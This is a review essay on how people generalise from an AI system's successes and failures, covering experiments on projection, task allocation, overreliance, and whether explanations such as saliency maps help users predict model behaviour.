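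Part of the gap comes from the choice of problems, since the hard problems in the failure cases were somewhat easier than those in the success cases. Dreyfuss and Raux also suggest that people may reason directly from one problem to a similar one, without thinking about ability. Because people always had to predict the result on a hard problem, this kind of reasoning would have made a success on a hard problem more impressive and a failure on an easy one less relevant. Under either explanation, the evidence that mistakes on easy problems are especially damaging is weaker than the evidence that successes on hard problems impress people.

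### Dividing work between people and a machine

Projection matters more when someone has to decide which tasks to give a machine. A manager who sees the machine beat people at hard tasks will conclude, under the ability model, that it is more able than people and must also beat them at easy tasks. The manager then gives it every task. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that for someone who projects fully, giving the machine only the hard tasks or only the easy ones is never stable, even when that would be the best choice. Giving it no tasks is always stable, because a manager who never uses the machine sees nothing that would change their belief.

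They tested a weaker version of this prediction with 117 people. Participants saw 60 math problems. Half were "blue" grade-school problems, which people solved 78% of the time, and half were "green" high-school problems, which people solved 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of each. For every problem, participants picked the AI or a random human and learned whether their pick had succeeded. They then assigned ten more problems of each color. The best choice was to give the blue ones to people and the green ones to the AI.

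About half of the participants were given an AI called "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others were given a "black box", described without any human reference. The Morgan group was more likely to give the AI everything (34% vs. 15%) and less likely to choose the best division (55% vs. 73%). Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that humanlike features encourage projection, which fits theories of anthropomorphism. The black-box wording also lowered people's opinion of the AI, which could have produced the same result, but the difference remained about as large after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for people's initial expectations.

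In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box wording also reduced the number who gave the AI everything, but it did not lead more people to the best division. Dreyfuss and Raux thought participants had misjudged how hard the problems were for humans, so they labeled the colors "grade school" and "high school" in the second round. The evidence for better choices therefore comes from a small sample of people who were given a hint that users of a real system may not get.

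The mistake also made little difference to the number of problems solved. At these success rates, the best division solves 14.4 of the 20 problems on average, and giving the AI everything solves 13.2. Even in the Morgan group, a majority settled on the division that someone who projected fully would never keep to. Sixty rounds of immediate feedback seem to have corrected many people, or those people had not projected fully to begin with.

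### Reasonable and unreasonable mistakes

Many mistakes occur on tasks with no obvious level of difficulty. A chatbot may misunderstand a question, for example, and some misunderstandings are more like a person's than others. Dreyfuss and Raux studied such misunderstandings using Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the closest match to a parent's question in a set of questions whose answers the site's staff have checked, and displays that match's answer. When the match is wrong, the parent gets a sound answer to a different question.

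If a parent asks Dewey which brand of car seat to buy, it might advise on whether to install the seat in the front or the back, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person who was half listening could have given the first. Dreyfuss and Raux collected five pairs of real exchanges like these. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but had judged one much more likely to come from a reasonable human.

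They then recruited 905 people who had young children or were expecting. Everyone read the same three helpful exchanges and then two failures, which were the more reasonable ones for the first group and the less reasonable ones for the second. Both groups lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy, but the second group's estimates fell by 80% more. Afterward everyone chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles. In the first group 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% in the second. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. Those are only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is stronger evidence.

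Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the second group drew the wrong conclusion. Dewey measures the similarity of texts in its own way, so an absurd mismatch need not mean that it is less accurate overall, and users find most of its answers very useful. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because a chatbot with a worse matching method might well produce more absurd answers, and they did not compare Dewey with one. The experiment does show that people react to how human a mistake looks, even when its practical consequences for them are the same.

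### An experiment that found no extra penalty

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to discourage people from using an AI tool more than errors on hard ones. They had 577 American adults watch an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions, ranging from simple chains of three boxes to branching diagrams with seven. The researchers arranged for one, three or five attempts to fail. The failures came on the simplest diagrams in half the conditions and on the most complex in the other half.

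Participants then bid to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. After each bid the computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule nobody gains by bidding less than using the tool is worth to them. Someone who cares only about the money and thinks the tool will succeed half the time should bid 25 cents.

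More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. Bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

This result conflicts less with the earlier ones than it first appears to. Raising the error rate people saw from 10% to 50% lowered their bids by only 6 cents. At that rate, the 5-point difference that Dreyfuss and Raux found between failures on easy and hard tasks would lower bids by less than a cent, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. (The conversion is rough, because it treats a difference in belief as a difference in error rate.) Anthis and colleagues did find a small difference in the expected direction when they asked people how useful they thought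 AI would be. They also mention an earlier study in which people rated a model as less accurate if its errors came on tasks labeled easy.

The designs also differ in how much people could learn. In their prediction experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed people a single success or failure, so participants had to assume the rest. Anthis and colleagues showed ten attempts in rising or falling order of difficulty, so that the pattern would be easy to see. Participants who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams no longer needed to guess at its general ability. They might bid less on simple diagrams and more on complex ones, and their average bid across a mixture of both would hardly change.

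Anthis and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They distinguish between whether a machine's pattern of errors matches what people expect and whether people can see that pattern clearly. A calculator is nothing like a person, but its strangeness doesn't bother people because they know what it can do. In an exploratory analysis, they found that easy errors did lower the bids of people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, at least when there were five errors. From the formula for λ, we would expect these people to project most, but this subgroup result needs to be replicated before we can rely on it much.

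### Choosing what to ask

A pattern of errors matters in practice because people decide which questions to give a system. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, build this into the way they evaluate a model. An ordinary benchmark uses a fixed set of questions. If t(x) is 1 when the model f answers question x correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and p(x) is the share of the test that question x makes up, then

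benchmark score = Σ p(x) t(x)

but

performance in use = Σ h(x | f) t(x)

where h(x | f) is the share of question x among those that people choose to give this particular model. Their choices depend on what they believe it can do, and those beliefs come from the few answers they have seen. Vafa and colleagues call the link between the two the human generalization function. It takes a question x′ and the model's answer to it, and returns the person's belief that the model will answer another question x correctly.

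Two imaginary language models illustrate how people can conclude too much from a machine's successes. The first can do all of arithmetic and nothing else. The second can do all of arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Users soon learn that the first model is good only for arithmetic, so they give it nothing else. They see the second model handle multivariable calculus and conclude that it can do any mathematics. If they then give it equal numbers of questions from all three subjects, it gets a third of them wrong, while the first model gets none wrong. The second model therefore does worse in use, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question.

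To measure how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how the model had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimates, so the researchers trained a program to pick pairs more likely to change them. The ability model can account for the unchanged estimates if people think of ability as specific to a field. Someone may see mathematics and physics as related skills and literature as a separate one.

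People revised their beliefs in fairly predictable ways. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict which pairs of questions would change a person's belief. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its predictions also match the ability model. It predicts that a correct answer to a basic question about color will do little to raise people's confidence that a model can do chemistry, but that a wrong answer is more likely to change their minds.

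Vafa and colleagues then compared eight language models, from small open ones to GPT-4, by how well people's beliefs would match what each could do. GPT-4 ranked first when they weighted right and wrong answers equally, but last when they weighted wrong answers heavily, as for a user who would need to be 99% sure before relying on the model. Larger models could do worse where mistakes are serious, because people expected too much of them.

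This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the beliefs in the comparison came from BERT's imitation of the survey answers rather than from people who had used the eight models. Also, at the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much doubt people have about the questions a model gets wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best small model 0.392, which is a slight difference. The simulated users gave each model about a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it went on to fail. The more serious problem may be that people had so little idea which questions any of the models would fail.

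Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a related conclusion from a mathematical model, not an experiment. In their model, a worker with limited time can do a few projects carefully or rush through many, and a more capable AI makes it sensible to spend less time on each. A worker who overestimates the AI spends too little time on each project, and over some range total output falls as the AI improves. If the worker underestimates the AI, output still rises as it improves, but more slowly.

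### How uneven are models now?

The AI systems in the studies by Dreyfuss and Raux and by Vafa and colleagues date from 2022 to 2024, and GPT-3.5's errors on school mathematics are no longer typical of current models. The experiments still show how people reason from one answer to the next. Whether that reasoning misleads them today depends on whether current models still fail at things people find easy.

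Deep-learning models still fail at tasks that people find easy, though less often and mostly with images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and close variants of the same question, the average for those five fell to about 86%. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. These figures don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly.

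SimpleBench is a text-only set of trick questions in everyday language. Its makers once advertised that ordinary people outscored every model on it, but they have now crossed out that claim. People can still be far ahead on visual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Newer models may do better.

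Kelly and colleagues contrast such failures with recent feats of AI, including gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest. People who reason by the ability model take success at something so hard as strong evidence of high ability, so they will expect the same AI to count coffee mugs without fail. In the ChatGPT experiment, hard successes influenced people more than easy failures did, so the more likely mistake today may be overreliance, or accepting an output when it is wrong. No experiment has yet tested this with current models.

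### Learning where a machine fails

A person who uses the same system every day could in principle learn which tasks it gets wrong, rather than guess from its general ability. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues (2019), studied when this is possible. Participants played a game in which they judged whether objects from an assembly line were defective. An AI made a recommendation each time, and players could accept it or work out the answer themselves. Because the objects were invented, players had no prior expectations about which ones would be hard.

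Players did better when they could describe the AI's errors with a simple rule that involved few features of the object, and when the AI failed every time the rule applied. An AI that always fails on small red objects is easy to work with, because the player can check those and accept the rest. If an AI with the same accuracy fails on only some small red objects and on a few others, the player has no definite rule to learn.

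The diagram tool in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues made learnable errors, which is another reason to expect little projection there. The errors in *Humanity's First Exam* are mostly not learnable, since a model may answer a question correctly and then fail on a repeat or a close variant. They are also rare. If a model gets 97% of such questions right, a person who asks it twenty has a better than even chance of seeing no mistakes.

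What people learn about a system can also go out of date. In a second paper from 2019, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues point out that a more accurate version of an AI can make a worse partner if it introduces errors where the old version was reliable. Suppose the bank's old network judges 80 of every 100 loan applicants correctly, and a loan officer has learned to recognize the other 20 and judges those correctly without its help. Together they get all 100 right. The bank then installs a new network that judges 85 correctly, but 10 of its 15 errors fall among the 80 applicants for whom the officer has learned to accept the network's decision. The officer doesn't notice the change and lets those 10 wrong decisions through. Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which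 here is 70 out of 80. In their experiments, updates that introduced such errors could lower a team's performance even though the AI had improved.

People don't always notice a change in performance on their own, either. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 trial by the research group METR in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, but still believed afterward that they had saved time. Unlike the participants who divided math problems between people and an AI, they received no message after each task about how their choice had turned out.

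First impressions can also persist. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*, Mahsan Nourani and colleagues (2021) had people check cooking videos for breaches of kitchen rules, helped by a system that recognized the cook's actions. The system recognized some activities well and others badly, and the researchers varied which ones people saw first. People who saw its strengths first went on to trust it too much and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on their own judgment and made fewer errors, but they underestimated what the system could do.

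The ability model can't explain this, because the order of the evidence makes no difference in Bayes' rule. With the invented success rates from earlier, an easy failure divides the odds of high ability by six and a hard success multiplies them by six. A person who sees both should return to even odds, whichever came first.

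## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

People can learn to predict a model by watching it, so an explanation has to add to what they learn that way. Researchers ran most of the experiments on this question between 2018 and 2022, using image and text classifiers, a game-playing agent and a simple price formula. Those models are long out of date, so people's scores on them are little guide to how predictable current models are. The comparisons between people with and without explanations should stay relevant longer, because they concern what a person can do with a saliency map or a list of feature weights, and researchers still use both.

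### Feedback compared with explanations

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues had 280 online workers predict the behavior of a network that answers questions about pictures. Each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different pictures, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted only whether the network would answer correctly, while others predicted its exact answer. The network's answers followed patterns that an attentive person could learn. For instance, when asked about the color of a small object, it might name the most prominent color in the picture, even if the object wasn't in it.

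Some workers found out after each practice picture what the network had done. This feedback raised their test scores from 63% to 76% for predicting whether it would be right, and from 21% to 51% for predicting its exact answer. They must have learned more than the network's most common answer to each question, because giving that answer every time would have scored only 31% on the second task.

Some workers also saw an explanation. This was either a chart of the network's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden, or one of two kinds of map showing what had influenced the network. Explanations made no significant difference, whether workers saw them throughout, only during practice, or only in the test and without feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

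### Tables and text

Hase and Bansal ran their forward and counterfactual tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The tests used two networks, the income classifier and one that judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive. They covered LIME, three other explanation methods, and a combination of all four. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the output, such as the presence of a certain word. The "decision boundary" method lists a series of edits that would flip the output, and the "prototype" method shows a similar example. The table gives the change in simulation accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations.

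| Explanation | Film reviews (63% before) | Income records (71% before) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on the income records was statistically significant, and it could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test instead, the only significant gain was for prototypes in the counterfactual test (9.5 points). Chance alone would produce about one significant result in twenty comparisons, and they found two, so even these gains are uncertain.

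If attributions do work better on tables, a likely reason is that every record in a table has the same few columns. A student who learns that education raises the model's output can use that to predict the output for the next record, but knowing a word's weight in one film review doesn't help with a review without that word.

Hase and Bansal describe a case where every method failed. The network had rated a review positive when it described "a bittersweet film" as "rich with human events". When the wording was changed to "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", the network rated it negative. Anchor's rule depended on the word "bittersweet", which was no longer there. LIME gave the altered words such small weights that nobody would have expected them to matter. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct, about what guessing would achieve.

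### Biased and ordinary image classifiers

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect the cat or horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, everyone could study 12 similar examples and the network's result on each. Half also saw saliency maps for the examples, but never for the photograph they had to judge. Those who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

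The maps changed what people noticed. Among participants who saw maps, 84% of the features they thought the network used were ones a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% among participants without maps. Those with maps said less about color or background. This would be a mistake if the network relied on a general property such as contrast, which a map can't assign to any one region. The maps also had little to highlight when the network had missed an animal.

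With or without maps, people predicted fewer than half of the network's mistakes. They expected it to be right on 67% of the photographs, but it was right on only 43%, a set the researchers had chosen to include many that it got wrong. We would expect this from projection, since the network may fail to recognize a cat that is obvious to a person.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found much larger benefits on some tasks. They tested 1,150 online workers on three pairs of categories:

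- **Huskies and wolves.** The researchers trained this network on biased photographs, so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and not on the animal.
- **Leaves from two plant families.** The leaves' shapes do not distinguish the families, so people had to notice details such as veins.
- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** An ordinary image classifier often confuses these two species.

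Each worker saw five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new ones, and did this three times with different images. About 30 people tried each type of map on each task, and they saw maps only while learning. One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps of whatever naturally catches the eye, regardless of the network, to test whether any map at all would make people pay closer attention. These are the average scores over the three tests for three of the six methods, with an asterisk where a method was significantly better than no map.

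| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map unrelated to the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Simple gradient map | 66% | 85%* | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74%* | 85%* | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82%* | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM helped people most with the huskies and wolves but didn't help at all with the foxes. A map that highlights the snow behind a wolf nearly reveals the network's decision rule, but one that highlights a fox's ears shows only where to look, not which ear shape the network associates with each species. Colin and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two categories. The more alike they were, the less the maps helped. The idea fits the results well, but the study used only three pairs of categories, so something else about the fox task could be responsible.

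Many real networks are more like the fox classifier than the husky one. But the husky result suggests that maps can reveal a simple bias located in one part of the image, and finding biases is one of the main reasons to use maps.

Whether people can see an explanation during the test seems to matter less. Colin and colleagues found their largest gains with the maps hidden, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no gain even with explanations visible. A possible exception is Hase and Bansal's prototypes, which helped in the counterfactual test, where the explanation of the original input stayed on the screen, but not in the forward test, where students had to work from memory. The two tests also differ in other ways, so visibility may not explain the difference in results.

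### Describing an agent without predicting it

So far, this section has judged people's understanding of a system by how well they predict what it will do. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) also measured people's descriptions of a system, and the two measures gave different results. Their system was an agent that had learned a simple war game by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with points as the reward. At each turn, it had to attack an object in one of four areas of the map.

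The researchers recruited 124 students, none of them computer science majors. At each of 14 decision points, students predicted the agent's target, then saw what it did. One group got no explanation. The others saw saliency maps, "reward bars" (which showed how many points of each kind the agent expected from each option), or both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

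Students who had seen both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. The reward bars were especially informative. Eight students, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, a flaw left over from its training.

No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, and the explanation that led to the most accurate predictions varied from one decision to the next. At four decisions, at least 75% of the students without explanations predicted correctly. At three others, students with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. One student with no explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while another who had both explanations tried to weigh several factors and got it wrong. Students with both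 explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

A good description may not be enough to predict what an agent will do, because it leaves out how much each factor counts. A student can know that the agent weighs its own health against the points on offer and still not know which will matter more in a particular case.

### When people can see the whole rule

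With deep networks, a poor result can always be blamed on an explanation that leaves something out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem by using a model simple enough to show in full. It estimated the prices of apartments in New York:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For the first of four experiments, the researchers split 1,250 online workers into five groups. One group saw this formula at work, and another saw only its two inputs and the resulting price. Two more groups used a version with eight inputs, again with or without the formula. The fifth group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so the groups with a model differed only in what they saw. For each apartment, people in these groups first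 predicted the model's price, then saw it, and finally estimated what the apartment had actually sold for.

Seeing the model's formula helped people predict the model only when the formula had few inputs. People who saw the two-input formula were clearly the best at predicting the model, while those who saw the eight-input formula did worse than even those who saw no formula.

The researchers also included apartments that the model would get wrong. One was an imaginary 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it prices this apartment at $1,516,000. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices more typical of the United States, gave the same result.

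Predicting what a model will do and catching its mistakes take different knowledge. A person can predict the model's price from the formula alone, but to see that the price is wrong, they have to notice the odd layout and realize that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom home. The formula doesn't include bedrooms, so it gives no reason to think about them.

Predicting the model's output well may even have made people's own estimates worse. People with the formula correctly worked out that the model would give a very high price, and this number was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. People without it tended to guess too low, apparently because they assumed the model would find the layout as strange as they did. Their lower guess may have kept their final estimate closer to a sensible price.

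That can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment, with 800 people, didn't ask anyone to predict the model's output, and people who saw the formula still corrected the model's mistakes less than those who didn't. The gap was no longer significant when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. It had also disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people priced all the apartments themselves before seeing the model.

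Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula overloaded people with information and made them overlook the strange layout, although three numbers and a sum don't seem like much of an overload. On ordinary apartments, people followed the two-input formula no more closely than the opaque model with eight inputs, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the visible arithmetic made the price look justified. The warning's success suggests that attention was at least part of the problem.

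Alqaraawi and colleagues object that these results don't carry over to modern systems, since anyone can predict a linear formula by simple multiplication. This is a fair point about the high simulation scores, but it is less persuasive about the missed mistakes, because mistakes should be easiest to spot in a formula that people can follow completely.

### Were the tests fair to the explanations?

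One possible objection to these experiments is that their explanation methods gave people an inaccurate account of the network. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They created the data and the classifier themselves, so they knew which part of each input decided the output. Two hundred people saw line graphs with a highlighted region and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each graph A or B. They had 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it. The highlighting overlapped with the region that decided the label by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group.

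Accuracy did make a difference. People predicted worse at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, though 55% was no worse than 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So some of the older methods may have failed because they were too inaccurate. But even when the highlighting was perfect, only some participants did much better than chance. Some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, the reverse of what happened with the game-playing agent. (The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the highlighting helped overall.)

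The older data also suggest that weak methods are not the only problem. Colin and colleagues scored each map for faithfulness by removing the regions it ranked as most important and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. More faithful maps were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less so. The maps in the picture-question experiment did contain some useful information. A small network that Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained to predict failures was right 73% of the time using the question and the saliency map, compared with 65% using the question and features of the picture. This suggests that people may fail to extract information that is there, although the small network had far more examples to learn from than any worker did.

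In some experiments people learned quickly from other sources, so a lack of practice doesn't seem to explain why explanations failed to help. Fifty pictures with feedback more than doubled workers' scores at predicting exact answers, and Grad-CAM helped people predict the husky classifier after only five examples. Still, the sessions were short, the longest about two hours. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend studies lasting days or weeks, and an explanation that is confusing at first might become useful to someone who sees it every day.

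The strongest defense of explanations is that the experiments may have been too small to detect their benefit. Hase and Bansal had about four people for each combination of explanation and data, and most of their margins of error were around nine points or more in either direction, so they could easily have missed a true benefit of five points, about what Alqaraawi and colleagues found. The extra practice built into Hase and Bansal's forward test, which Colin and colleagues criticize, would make explanations look better than they are, so it can't account for the disappointing results.

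The null results make it unlikely that explanations greatly improve people's predictions in general, since the biggest gains came from tasks where the network's rule was simple enough to state in a sentence. But these results don't prove that explanations are useless for prediction.

### Do people know which explanations help them?

People's ratings of an explanation don't always show whether it helped them predict the model, so researchers still need simulation tests. Hase and Bansal had students rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the combined explanation got the highest average ratings on both kinds of data. On the income records, LIME improved students' predictions, but the combined explanation had almost no effect (+0.3 points) despite an average rating of 5.1.

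Individual ratings were no better at indicating whether someone would predict the model's output correctly. For both text and tables, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that this range allows for a modest relationship.

In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people's ratings tracked their accuracy only in the group with perfectly correct highlighting. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use ratings to find bad explanations, because the ratings were uninformative when the explanations contained errors. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

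People's stated confidence in a model can also differ from how closely they follow it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-input formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people given the opaque eight-input version, but they followed its prices no more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* that researchers should stop judging explanations by how much users trust them. They propose instead randomly assigning people to do a task with or without the explanation and comparing how well the two groups do.

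### How rarely researchers test with people

Few papers on explainable AI report testing explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these, set aside 16 that were off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation with people.

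The true share is probably higher, because the search missed experiments described in other words. The abstract by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, mentions 3,800 participants but contains none of the required phrases. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which involved users. They point out that even if the true count were ten times theirs, the share would be only 7%.

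Many of the tests they did find were poor. Thirteen papers didn't say how many people took part. Some only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

Cost is the usual reason given for not testing explanations on people, although Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one of their tasks at about $50. A cheaper option is to replace the participants with another model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a second model to predict the first model's outputs, and measures how much more accurate it becomes when it also receives explanations. Because the second model receives explanations of the test inputs too, an explanation could score well just by revealing the output.

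Language models can also take the place of human participants, but Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that they may largely ignore the explanations. The researchers asked language models to predict the outputs of several text classifiers on test items chosen so that the classifiers were right only half the time. Given only a description of the task and the category names, without examples or explanations, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers. Adding explanations slightly improved the scores of three of the four language models and lowered the scores of the fourth.

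One remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the language model can't answer from its own knowledge. Poché and colleagues showed how this can go wrong by adding a fake explanation that only revealed the category's name, such as "surgeon" for "Class 1". It contained nothing about how the classifier worked, but it scored higher than every real method they compared it with. They recommend including a fake explanation like this in any such test, and using more items that the classifier gets wrong. The language models they used were fairly small, so larger ones might make more use of explanations, but people might not respond in the same way.

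## How does a person turn an explanation into a prediction?

Unless an explanation reveals the network's output, the reader has to infer it. A saliency map might show that a network relied on one corner of a photograph, but not which label it assigned. Most experiments on explanations record whether people predict the output correctly, which reveals little about how they reach their predictions. Two research groups have proposed step-by-step models of this reasoning, one for saliency maps and one for the scores that attribution methods give to the entries in a table.

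### Comparing the map with one's own

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people interpret a saliency map by comparing it with the maps they would have drawn themselves. In one trial, a network had labeled a picture of a toaster as a quill, and people had to say which of the two labels it had chosen. Before seeing a map, most people expected "toaster". They presumably also had an idea of which parts of the picture would matter for each label. If the network's map looks more like the map a person would draw for "quill" than the one they would draw for "toaster", that person should shift toward "quill".

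Bayes' rule describes the shift. For a picture x, a map e and a label c,

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

where the sum runs over the possible labels c′. The prior, P(c | x), is the chance that the person gives to label c without an explanation. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), is how well the map fits that label. It falls exponentially as the map departs from the one the person would have drawn:

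p(e | c, x) = k exp[−k(1 − s)]

Here s is the similarity between the two maps, and k, the decay rate, sets how quickly the likelihood falls. Yang and colleagues compute s from the overlap between the highlighted regions:

s = Σ eᵢmᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² × √Σ mᵢ²)

where eᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the network's map and mᵢ its brightness in the person's. Identical maps have a similarity of 1, and maps with no highlighted area in common have a similarity of 0.

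Some invented numbers show how the formulas work. Suppose that a person gives "toaster" a 0.7 chance and "quill" 0.3. The network's map has a similarity of 0.2 to the person's toaster map and 0.8 to the person's quill map, and the decay rate is 3. Leaving out the k in front of the exponential, which is the same for both labels and cancels, the two products are

toaster: 0.7 × exp(−3 × 0.8) = 0.064

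quill: 0.3 × exp(−3 × 0.2) = 0.165

Dividing 0.165 by the total gives "quill" a chance of about 0.72. The person has changed their mind.

Only the difference between the two similarities matters. Here it is 0.6, which multiplies the odds of "quill" by exp(3 × 0.6), or about six. If the similarities are equal, the map does not change the odds. This might explain why maps did not help Colin and colleagues' participants with the foxes. Someone asked to mark what identifies each species would probably circle the ears and face both times. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on saliency maps, lists the fox result among the maps' limitations.

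The formula also implies that a map unlike either of the person's own will have no effect, which is harder to believe. If the network's map highlights a patch of bare wall, people may well decide that the network is confused and predict that it will choose the wrong label. The formula can't account for this inference because it only compares how well the map fits each label.

### Why the likelihood falls exponentially

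The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who asked how far people and animals extend what they learn about one thing to another. A bird that has eaten one earthworm has to decide whether a slightly different-looking one is also food. In 1987 Shepard proposed a universal law of generalization, in which the tendency to treat two things alike falls roughly exponentially as they become less similar, steeply at first and then more slowly.

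The law concerns psychological rather than physical distance. Shepard estimated psychological distance from how often people confused two items or how similar they judged them to be, using a procedure that places similar items close together in an imaginary space. The exponential pattern appeared for geometric shapes, speech sounds and Morse code signals, and for colors in humans and pigeons.

These were simple stimuli in small sets. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, with 120 pictures of each. They analyzed more than 600,000 judgments. Some people rated how similar two pictures were, and others answered questions such as how likely one animal was to have an enzyme found in another. An exponential curve fit better than a straight line in every case,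 although a simple quadratic curve did nearly as well. The advantage over the straight line was small for the enzyme questions. With animals, for example, the exponential explained 52% of the variation in people's answers and the line 50%.

The law therefore has good support, but saliency maps are a new application for it. In *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, Tenenbaum and Griffiths point out that Shepard's original version covers only generalization from one known item to one new item, both of them points in a continuous space. Yang and colleagues do compare one map with another, but they calculate similarity from pixels rather than asking people how alike the maps look.

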